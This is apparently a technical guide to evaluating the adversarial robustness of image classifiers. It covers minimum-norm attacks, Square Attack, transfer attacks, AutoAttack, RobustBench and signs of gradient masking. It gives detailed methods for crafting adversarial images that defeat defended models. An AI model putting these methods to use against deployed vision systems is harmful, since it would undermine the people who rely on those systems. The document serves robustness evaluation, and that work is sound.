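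Many attack programs return only the last image they tried, so AttackBench wraps the model in code that records the closest adversarial example produced during the run. An evaluator who runs the same library directly may get larger distances than the benchmark reports, and should add a similar wrapper.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) use these results to examine how reliable the tests behind robustness claims are. They warn against using library attacks without checking the code. They name σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistently strong attacks, and publish the rankings on an online leaderboard that accepts new entries. Since a new entry can change older scores, anyone quoting the leaderboard should give the date.

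Current practice has moved away from the older attacks. The 2026 pool that Scionis and colleagues used to build attack ensembles contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN, σ-zero and their version of Auto-PGD. It does not include DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or FAB.

### When to add a minimum-norm attack to PGD

A minimum-norm attack is most useful when the evaluator needs accuracy at many budgets. It also helps when a defence's budget was chosen arbitrarily, because the perturbation sizes it finds show whether many images fail just beyond that budget. If accuracy falls from 55% at 8/255 to 30% at 9/255, the evaluator should report it.

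A minimum-norm attack can also check a PGD result at a single budget ε. The evaluator runs it on the images that survived PGD and counts an image as broken if the distance it finds is at most ε. PGD can in turn correct the minimum-norm attack's distances. If PGD broke an image with a change of 7.5/255 and the minimum-norm attack returned 11/255, the evaluator should record 7.5/255 for that image. If this happens often, the minimum-norm attack is too weak for the model, and the rest of its robust accuracy curve is probably too high as well.

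The evaluator can then use the distances to decide which images to attack further with the remaining computation. Provided the attack is working properly, an image with a distance of 8.3/255 is a much better candidate for more restarts at ε = 8/255 than one with a distance of 20/255. The first image's perturbation only has to shrink slightly to fit within ε, while the second image would need a very different adversarial example.

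The choice of attack depends on the norm. In ℓ2, DDN and Auto-PGD had the same average in AttackBench, but DDN was 7.6 points better on the certified model and Auto-PGD was 9.6 points better on the one with obfuscated gradients, so it is worth running both, especially on an unfamiliar defence. In ℓ∞, targeted Auto-PGD already scored 99.8% on the model adversarially trained with extra data, so a minimum-norm attack would add little at a single budget there. FMN is a reasonable choice for measuring the whole curve.

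DeepFool is still useful for a quick first look. On that model, it used 57 forward passes per image in ℓ2, compared with 999 for DDN. If it finds many perturbations below the claimed budget, and the perturbed images are still misclassified after clipping, these results count against the claim. If it finds only large perturbations, the evaluator has learned very little and should run a stronger attack.

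## Adding gradient-free attacks and combining all results

PGD, Auto-PGD and the minimum-norm attacks all use the gradients of the model being tested. If a defence masks those gradients, these attacks can all fail on the same images, and an evaluator may mistake the failures for robustness. Gradient-free attacks and transfer attacks, which use the gradients of a different model, can break images that the others miss. The evaluator then has to combine the results image by image.

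### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, needs only the classifier's scores. It is a random search that proposes changes and keeps those that help. The ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a random square region. In each colour channel, set the change inside the square to either +ε or −ε.
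3. Clip the result to the valid range and run the classifier on it. Keep the new image if the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk. Otherwise, go back to the previous image.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each query is one forward pass. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. Croce and Hein start with squares that cover 80% of the image, or about 29 pixels on a side for CIFAR-10. They use a schedule designed for 10,000 queries but stop after 5,000, so the squares never reach their smallest size.

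Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the first layer. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Changing every pixel by 8 alters about half of the rounded values. Square Attack only makes changes of that size, so it can measure their effect on the scores and keep the ones that help.

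A published CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues shows the same effect. It uses the k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and makes the output jump as the image changes. The model has a clean accuracy of 79.28%, and its original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB broke no images. APGD left 39.99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack left 20.44%. Even that was a large overestimate, since Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts cut accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images.

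Square Attack also did at least as well as the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST models, beating them by up to 5.6 points. It was much weaker on most other models. It left Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with 66.63% accuracy, compared with 59.54% under targeted APGD. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the figures were 46.8% and 27.7%. High accuracy under Square Attack alone is therefore poor evidence of robustness. Attacks that use only the predicted label can be weaker still. Croce and colleagues note that a leaderboard based on RayS, a strong attack of this kind, tended to give higher accuracies than the defences' own papers reported.

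### Transfer attacks from a surrogate model

A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model and then tries them on the target, so only the surrogate needs usable gradients. The attack works when the two models make similar mistakes. It belongs in a white-box evaluation too, since an attacker who knows the target can also train or download a surrogate.

Croce and Hein used this method on a family of classifiers by Grathwohl and colleagues. JEM-1 and JEM-10 refine the input image with one or ten random steps before classifying it, while JEM-0 does not refine it. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 and reused the same adversarial images on the other two. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 8.15% for JEM-1 and 9.92% for JEM-10, compared with roughly 42% and 48% in the original results.

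The surrogate is rarely so closely related to the target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026, first released in November 2025), Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum tested nine transfer attacks on 181 models, using 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The ℓ∞ budgets were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each dataset, the defended surrogates were the available defended models with the lowest, median and highest robustness under AutoAttack. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the average error rate of the defended targets.

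| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, mean of nine attacks | CIFAR-10, best attack | ImageNet, mean of nine attacks | ImageNet, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.54 | 4.61 | 1.70 | 3.67 |
| Least robust defended | 7.15 | 11.72 | 3.41 | 6.28 |
| Median defended | 9.00 | 17.19 | 4.22 | 8.07 |
| Most robust defended | 8.27 | 15.56 | 4.38 | 8.15 |

The best attack on CIFAR-10 was VNI-FGSM, which builds on the momentum method MI-FGSM. It added only 3.40 points with an undefended surrogate, compared with 17.19 with the median defended surrogate. Earlier benchmarks of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates, so they made defended models look safer than they are. But most attacks fooled undefended targets far more often when the surrogate was also undefended.

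Whether the surrogate is defended matters more than how robust it is. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models from across the range of robustness and used each as a surrogate. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so trying several surrogates is sensible.

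Transfer attacks are still a weak test of conventional defended models. The 66 CIFAR-10 targets kept an average accuracy of 70.5% under VNI-FGSM with the median surrogate. None of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Scionis and colleagues tested kept more than 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The two groups of models differ, but both come largely from RobustBench.

A good surrogate for a new defence is the same network trained the same way but without the component that might be masking the gradients. An evaluator comparing several defences on the same images can also test each model on the adversarial images already found for the others, which takes one forward pass per image.

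### Counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it

An attacker can try every attack on an image and needs only one to succeed, so measured robust accuracy counts only the images the model classifies correctly under all of them. Croce and Hein's results on 10,000 test images show the difference this makes for Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 model.

| Attack | Accuracy | Images still classified correctly |
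|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 69.62% | 6,962 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 29.73% | 2,973 |
| FAB, targeted | 29.10% | 2,910 |
| Square Attack | 66.77% | 6,677 |
| All four combined | 26.93% | 2,693 |

FAB was the best single attack, but the other three together fooled the model on 217 images that FAB missed. Averaging the four accuracies would give 48.8%, which is not the model's accuracy against any sensible attacker. Adding an ineffective attack would raise the average further without making the model more robust.

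The combined accuracy cannot be worked out from the separate percentages. If two attacks leave accuracies $a$ and $b$ on a model with clean accuracy $c$, all that follows for the combined accuracy $r$ is

$$\max(0,\; a + b - c) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

The upper end applies when one attack breaks every image that the other does, and the lower end when the attacks have as few broken images in common as possible. For targeted APGD and FAB on Wang and Zhang's model, $r$ could be anywhere from 0% to 29.10%. An evaluator who has only the percentages from two papers can quote the lower of the two if both papers used the same images, but can't claim any benefit from combining the attacks.

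The evaluator should save the adversarial image and the name of the attack for every success. Before counting the successes, they should classify each saved image again and check it against the perturbation budget, which catches attacks that return images outside the allowed set.

Each attack can run on only the images that earlier attacks left unbroken. This saves computation and gives the same combined accuracy as running every attack on all the images, provided the classifier is deterministic and the attacks treat each image separately. But the number of images each attack breaks then depends on the order of the attacks. If FAB runs third and breaks five images, it may be weak, or it may be strong and would also have broken most of the images already removed. To compare attacks, the evaluator has to run each one on all the images, or at least on the same sample of them.

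Randomised classifiers need a different rule, because they can label the same image differently on different runs. Croce and Hein classified each candidate image five times. For every test image, they kept the candidate that the model misclassified most often, and measured accuracy on the resulting set. Choosing and scoring candidates on the same few runs would understate accuracy, because some candidates would be chosen for chance errors, so the final measurement should use fresh runs.

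### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines the four attacks in the table above. Its settings are the same for every model, so evaluators can't weaken it by choosing poor ones. Croce and Hein tested it in 2020 on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, using the original networks where they could get them and retraining the others. The table shows how many of the 49 published accuracies each attack lowered on its own. It also gives each attack's largest shortfall, which is the most by which a model's accuracy under that attack exceeded its accuracy under the best single attack.

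| Attack | Setting | Published accuracies lowered | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 39 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 17 | 70 points |

Accuracy under the ensemble was lower than originally reported for every model except Qin and colleagues' network, where it was 0.03 points higher. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. The choice of images may explain a small part of some drops, since some papers had used only part of the test set.

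The 70-point figure for Square Attack comes from Croce and Hein, but their appendix contains a worse case. At ε = 0.02, a model by Pang and colleagues had 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted APGD.

The attacks fail on different models. Cross-entropy APGD had its largest shortfall on another of Pang and colleagues' models, where accuracy was 89.48% under that attack and 0% under both targeted attacks. FAB and targeted APGD did worst on Xiao and colleagues' model, where Square Attack was the strongest. On 41 of the 49 models, accuracy under the ensemble was within half a point of accuracy under its best single attack. The largest gap was 2.17 points, on Wang and Zhang's model. The main benefit of the ensemble is that nobody has to know beforehand which attack will work.

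AutoAttack needs less computation on less robust models, because once an attack succeeds on an image, it skips the remaining attacks for that image. For ℓ∞ attacks, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 192 forward and backward passes per image on a model that lost all its accuracy, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. These averages imply nearly 10,000 passes for an image that survives all four attacks, about half of them Square Attack's queries. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the more robust model would need about 67 million passes.

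AutoAttack also has a version for randomised classifiers, which uses untargeted losses. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step. Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and stops after 1,000 iterations to save time. The ensemble leaves out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. On all nine randomised models, AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

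Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Its fixed settings make results comparable, but they also let a developer tune a defence against its four attacks.

### RobustBench

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and publishes the results. Croce and colleagues do this themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They admit only models that meet three conditions:

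- **Gradients:** The model's gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general. This excludes defences that round their inputs, for example.
- **Determinism:** The same image always gives the same output.
- **No optimisation at test time:** The model doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each image, since computing gradients through one is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack measures them reliably. The rules keep the leaderboard's figures comparable, but they also exclude any good defence that breaks them. A developer who runs AutoAttack on an excluded defence and quotes the result as a "RobustBench score" is using the test on a model it was not meant for.

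Models admitted to the RobustBench leaderboard can still have misleading scores. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result may be unreliable, and RobustBench accepts results from other attacks, showing them in a separate column if they give a lower accuracy. For Xiao and colleagues' model, AutoAttack gave an accuracy of 18.50%, while Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced it to 7.40%. Anyone quoting the leaderboard should use the lower figure.

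The ℓ∞ leaders have changed since 2020, when Carmon and colleagues' model had the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy in Croce and Hein's test, at 59.53%. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, lists the models then in first place:

| Dataset | Leading model | Network | Accuracy in Wang's shortened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 74.1% |
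| CIFAR-100 | Zekai Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | Xu and colleagues | Swin-L | 58.3% |

These accuracies come from a shortened test, which Wang estimates gives results about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The list doesn't include the date Wang consulted the leaderboard, so anyone who needs the current order should check the site and note the date.

### Ensembles built by a greedy search

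AutoAttack's developers chose its four attacks by hand. Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) instead used an algorithm to choose which minimum-norm attacks to combine and how many passes to give each. Every attack in their pool could run from its normal start and towards each of nine wrong classes, and most could also run from five random starts. Each run had at most 1,000 passes. They built one ensemble per norm using 17 defended models and tested the ensembles on 13 others.

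The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble. At each round, it considers giving one run more passes, in multiples of 100, and computes

$$\text{gain per pass} = \frac{\text{rise in average optimality}}{\text{passes added}},$$

where optimality is AttackBench's measure of how close an attack comes to the smallest known perturbations. It makes the change with the largest gain per pass and repeats until the total allowance is used up or nothing helps. Suppose 400 passes of one attack would raise optimality by 8 points and 100 passes of another would raise it by 3. The algorithm picks the second option, because it gains 0.03 points per pass instead of 0.02. It then recalculates everything, since an attack is worth less once a similar one is in the ensemble. An earlier program, AutoAE, also allocated iterations greedily, but only for a single perturbation budget.

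Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger run extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 passes and continue if needed. If a candidate defence's robustness curve at 4,000 passes is below an established defence's curve at 12,000, more passes can't raise it.

The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The reference budgets are the usual ones for each norm and dataset.

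| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the reference budget | Average accuracy at the reference budget, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

At the ℓ∞ reference budget, four of the five good results were ties, and AutoAttack was stronger on all five ImageNet models. It also needed fewer passes, at most 6,691 per image on average. AutoAttack remains the better choice for a claim about one ℓ∞ budget.

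The ℓ2 result looks stronger, but the improvement seems to come mainly from testing models in a norm they were not trained for. None of the 13 held-out models was trained against ℓ2 changes. Five of the 17 models used to build the ensembles were, including one also trained against ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes. On four of those five, the 12,000-pass ensemble tied with AutoAttack, and on the other it was 0.1 points weaker.

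The comparison over whole curves probably favours the new ensembles slightly. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve bends downwards and then flattens out, a straight line runs above it and makes AutoAttack look weaker. The differences in ℓ∞ optimality are often only one or two tenths of a point, small enough for this error to matter. But AutoAttack needs those repeated runs to approximate the whole curve, while the ensemble provides it in one run.

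The pool contains no gradient-free attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. Adding Square Attack to the pool might not be enough to fix this. On conventional models, it uses thousands of passes and breaks few images that other attacks miss, so a greedy search over such models would probably leave it out. The models used to build the ensemble would also have to include some with masked gradients. Until both are added, an evaluator should run Square Attack separately on the images the ensemble fails to break.

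### What is lost when authors shorten the test

Wang's June 2026 paper proposes a new final layer for existing defended models. The layer classifies an image by its distance to each class's average, and builds those averages partly from the original classifier's predictions. Wang reports robust accuracy gains of 0.4 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The new layer makes the output jump when a prediction changes, so Wang used surrogates with smoother outputs, including the original classifier, and ran Square Attack directly on the full model. This tests robustness more carefully than running AutoAttack alone.

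To save computation, Wang left out FAB, reduced the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang says the resulting scores are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's, but argues that comparisons remain fair because every model was tested the same way.

That argument fails if the shortened test misses more adversarial examples on the new models than on the old ones. The half-point estimate comes from the old models because only they have leaderboard scores. Nobody has measured the corresponding error for the new layer, which Wang acknowledges is harder to attack. That error could exceed 0.5 points, which is already more than the smallest claimed gain.

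Testing on fewer images adds random error. A quarter of the CIFAR-100 test set is 2,500 images, so a gain of 0.4 points is a net change of 10 images. Suppose the new model resists the attack on 60 images where the old one failed, and fails on 50 where the old one resisted. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{60 + 50} \approx 10.5$ images, so the gain could easily be chance. The 5.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 is about 140 images, which is far too many to be chance.

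Wang dropped FAB because it posed little threat to the models in the study. That is reasonable for conventional defended models, where targeted APGD usually does slightly better. In Croce and Hein's test, though, FAB was the best single attack on several models with unusual gradients, including Wang and Zhang's. FAB might not have helped against the new layer itself, since it found no adversarial examples on Xiao and colleagues' discontinuous model. But it could have found some on the smoother surrogates.

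The new layer also makes broken images harder to count. It computes some of its class averages from the other images in the same batch, so an image's predicted label can depend on the rest of the batch. An adversarial image that succeeds in one batch may therefore fail in another. An evaluator would have to save the whole batch or fix the averages before testing.

When computation is limited, testing fewer images is safer than using fewer attacks or steps, because the error from a random sample can be calculated, while the error from a weaker attack is unknown and can differ between the models being compared. For gradient attacks, 1,000 images at 100 steps take the same computation as 2,500 images at 40 steps. At 74% accuracy, using the smaller sample widens the 95% margin of error from about ±1.7 to ±2.7 points. Both samples are too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points, but the smaller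 one leaves enough computation to run the full attack on each image.

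## Recognising when an attack has failed

An image that survives an attack counts as robust even if the attack was faulty. But a faulty attack often shows signs of failure, such as zero gradients or a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows. Many known failures come from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

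### Three causes of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, which had three causes.

A gradient-based attack can fail because the model's gradients are broken or missing. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the pixel to 0.67 leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero, while raising it to 0.71 changes the first zero to a one. Numerical errors can also break the gradient of a network whose layers are all differentiable.

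Some defences drop neurons or resize the image at random, so each gradient describes only one random draw. Suppose the gradient for a pixel value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from a single draw then has the right sign 63% of the time, and the average over ten draws has the right sign 85% of the time.

Gradients can vanish or explode in defences that run a network over the image many times before classifying it, because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by one factor for each pass. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gradient that starts at 1 rounds to zero after 150 passes if each pass halves it, and overflows after 128 if each pass doubles it.

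The paper's own attacks approximated the missing gradients, averaged over the randomness or avoided the long chain of computations. The table shows four of the seven defences, each without adversarial training.

| Defence | Cause | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Broken gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Broken gradients and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
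| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

The paper counts six of the seven defences as completely broken. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not mask their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

One of the original evaluations showed a sign that its attack was too weak. A thermometer-encoded model with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model, so the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples that the developers already had. A later attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

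### Catastrophic overfitting

A model can also learn to mask its gradients during training. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on FGSM examples keeps high accuracy against FGSM but suddenly loses nearly all its accuracy against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the problem in *Fast is better than free*, while looking for a form of adversarial training that needed less compute. They trained CIFAR-10 models on one-step attacks with ε = 8/255, then tested the models against 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

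| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy gave no hint of the collapse, and the model with the highest clean accuracy had no robustness at all.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples were too uniform. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Suppose a collapsed model's margin loss, which is positive when the model is wrong, is −3 at the original image, +1 after a change of 4 levels in the FGSM direction and −4 after 8. FGSM jumps straight to 8 levels and misses the error at 4, but PGD with steps of 2 levels passes through it. In Wong and colleagues'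 tests, PGD's changes to collapsed models tended to lie further inside the allowed range than its changes to a robust model. An evaluator can check for this by plotting a histogram of the changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, put the failure down to a loss surface that has become strongly curved near the image. They measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the allowed set:

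$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)\right].$$

If alignment is close to 1, the gradient barely changes direction within the budget and one long step works well. If it is close to 0, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the rest of the allowed set. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports that even a single-layer convolutional network with a few filters could collapse, so the problem doesn't require a deep network.

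They also argue that a random start helps mainly by making the training changes smaller. For a uniform random start, a step of size α between 0 and 2ε, and clipping to the budget, the average squared change per pixel value is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}.$$

The root-mean-square change is then 0.82ε for a step of 8/255, 0.89ε for 10/255 and ε for 16/255. Both collapsed models in the table were trained on full-sized changes. But those changes also put every value at the edge of its range, so the results fit Wong and colleagues' explanation equally well.

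A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse, as *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also found for longer training runs. The cause is still unsettled. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, attribute the collapse to an imbalance between the attack and the weight updates, while *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to drift in the weights.

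The collapse is much easier to detect than to explain. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy suddenly dropped. With this check, the two models that had failed reached 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD, though their clean accuracy was only about 71%. A sudden rise in accuracy under FGSM is also a warning sign. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images around epoch 13, just as accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell. The same paper also reports the collapse in models trained on a one-step version of DeepFool, so it is not limited to FGSM.

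Whether robust accuracy collapses can also depend on chance. Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with an older randomised version of FGSM, changing only the random seed. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 points. An evaluator who retrains such a defence should attack every copy, because a good result for one seed is weak evidence that another will do as well.

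### Warning signs and what to test next

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists results that should not occur if the attacks are working, as do Carlini and colleagues. The table adds the likely cause of each result and a test to run next.

| Observation | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | PGD is stuck, its steps are too large, or the code returns the wrong image | Plot the loss at every step for single images, try smaller steps and save the best image found |
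| A gradient-free or transfer attack breaks images that white-box attacks miss | Masked gradients | Examine the gradients on those images and run the gradient-free attack for longer |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Gradients that point the wrong way | Start the gradient attack from the points that sampling found |
| Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget | A coding error or unusable gradients | Attack the same network without the defence, using the same code |
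| Accuracy does not fall as ε grows | Steps too small for the larger budget, or numerical errors | Scale the step size with ε and start from the successes at smaller budgets |
| Many gradient entries are zero | Rounding inside the network, or very confident predictions | Find the layer where the gradient disappears, and try rescaling the logits |
| The gradient changes when recomputed on the same image | Randomness in the defence | Fix the random draw, confirm that the attack works, then bring the randomness back gradually |

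Most of these signs work because an attacker with more access or a larger budget can do everything a weaker one can. If the weaker attacker succeeds on an image where the stronger one fails, the stronger attacker has missed an adversarial example.

The attacks have to be compared image by image, because totals can hide a failure. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 600 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 400. The gradient attack breaks more, as expected, but if 150 of the 400 are not among the 600, it has still missed 150 adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images on a model with useful gradients. A handful may be due to chance, since another restart of the gradient attack could have broken them too. In Croce and Hein's test, Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks by a few points on the MNIST models, including conventional adversarially trained ones.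 A small gap is therefore not enough to conclude that gradients are masked without more tests.

In the unlimited-budget test, accuracy should reach zero, because an ℓ∞ budget of 1 lets an attacker replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues give a similar check for MNIST in ℓ2. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image with another label is less than 9, so a claim that the median distance to the nearest adversarial example is above 9 must be wrong.

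For random sampling, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand points on about a hundred images, starting far from the original and moving closer after each success. Finding nothing is weak evidence of robustness, because so few samples can easily miss rare adversarial examples.

### Why passing the checks is weak evidence

A warning sign shows that something is wrong, but an attack can also fail without producing one. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some completely ineffective defences to pass all of it.

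The unlimited-budget test is especially easy to overrate. Ma and colleagues tested models with imbalanced gradients. An unlimited attack succeeded on every image, yet PGD overstated the models' accuracy at 8/255 by more than 20 points. These models are a counterexample to the argument in *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it, that robustness at a small budget is more likely to be genuine if the model fails at larger ones.

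*Keep It Real* measured how much the loss varied over a region around an image. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 for one version of a compression defence and 0.316 for a version that restored more realistic images. The similar figures for the two versions support the paper's view that realism did not add masking. But the loss varied about six times as much for both versions as for the bare classifier, so their measured accuracy could be too high.

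Another common check compares the computed gradient with a slope measured directly. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small distance η, the two quantities

$$v^\top \nabla_x L(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}$$

should be nearly equal. *DRIFT* (2025) used this check to argue that its own randomised defence did not mask gradients on ImageNet. It tested ten random directions per image at distances of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and found a median gradient length of 1.67 and mismatches of about 0.001 to 0.01.

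The check is weaker when the directions are random. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. With a gradient length of 1.67, the typical slope is about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.004$. An absolute mismatch of 0.001 to 0.01 would be about as large as this slope, so the mismatch is informative only as a fraction of the slope. An evaluator can avoid the problem by also testing the gradient's own direction.

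The distances are also tiny. Moving 0.01 along a random direction changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, less than a hundredth of one pixel level. If a defence rounds pixel values to multiples of 16, the slope measured over so short a distance is almost always zero. This matches the computed gradient, even though that gradient is useless to an attacker. The check can reveal errors in the gradient code, but finding this kind of masking requires changes as large as the perturbation budget.

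### The k-winners-take-all model

Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, cited earlier as a success for Square Attack, shows how to read several warning signs together. Suppose one of its layers produces 5.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 1.0 and passes on only the two largest values, 5.0 and 4.1. If a small change to the image lowers the 4.1 to 3.9, the layer passes on 5.0 and 4.0 instead. Because the 4.0 comes from a different neuron, the rest of the network receives a different pattern and its output jumps.

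The computed gradient assumes that the same neurons keep winning. It is correct for a tiny change and wrong for any change that alters the winners. These are Croce and Hein's results at ε = 0.031, with a clean accuracy of 79.28%:

| Attack | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 10,000 | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 10,000 | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 10,000 | 32.34% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five restarts | 10,000 | 31.27% |
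| Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries | 10,000 | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack | 10,000 | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, ten runs of 10,000 queries | 500 | 8.0% |

FAB's result is the most obvious warning, since Square Attack made the model misclassify 5,884 images with the same budget. An evaluator who had run only FAB might have reported that the attack had not reduced the model's accuracy.

The APGD results look more plausible, since every version cut accuracy by roughly half or more, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 11 points below the best of them. On most CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack leaves accuracy several points higher than the best APGD version does. The untargeted DLR runs also did better than the targeted ones, which happened on none of the other 35 CIFAR and ImageNet models on which Croce and Hein compared them.

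Square Attack had not run long enough either. Accuracy under AutoAttack's combined attacks was 1.94 points lower than under Square Attack alone, so the gradient attacks broke 194 images that Square Attack had missed. When attacks with bad gradients can still break images that survived the gradient-free attack, the gradient-free attack needs more queries. The longer run, with up to 100,000 queries per image instead of 5,000, confirmed this.

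The smaller sample has a 95% margin of error of only about ±2.4 points, so it can't explain the drop to 8.0%. AutoAttack's 18.50% was therefore much too high, and more than half of the images it counted as robust probably had adversarial examples. Even 8.0% is an upper bound, and these results don't show that Square Attack had stopped improving.

### Automatic indicators and planted examples

Checking these signs by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate the work. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six indicators for gradient-based attacks:

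- **Unavailable gradients:** the attack receives no usable gradient.
- **Unstable predictions:** the loss changes erratically close to the current image.
- **Silent success:** the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different image.
- **Incomplete optimisation:** the loss is still improving when the attack stops.
- **Transfer failure:** the attack fools the substitute model used to compute gradients but not the real one.
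- **Unconstrained failure:** the attack fails even without a budget.

Each indicator has a corresponding fix. A silent success requires only a code change to save the adversarial example, and incomplete optimisation requires more steps or a different step size. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on more than 15 models from three application areas and used them to find and correct faulty evaluations.

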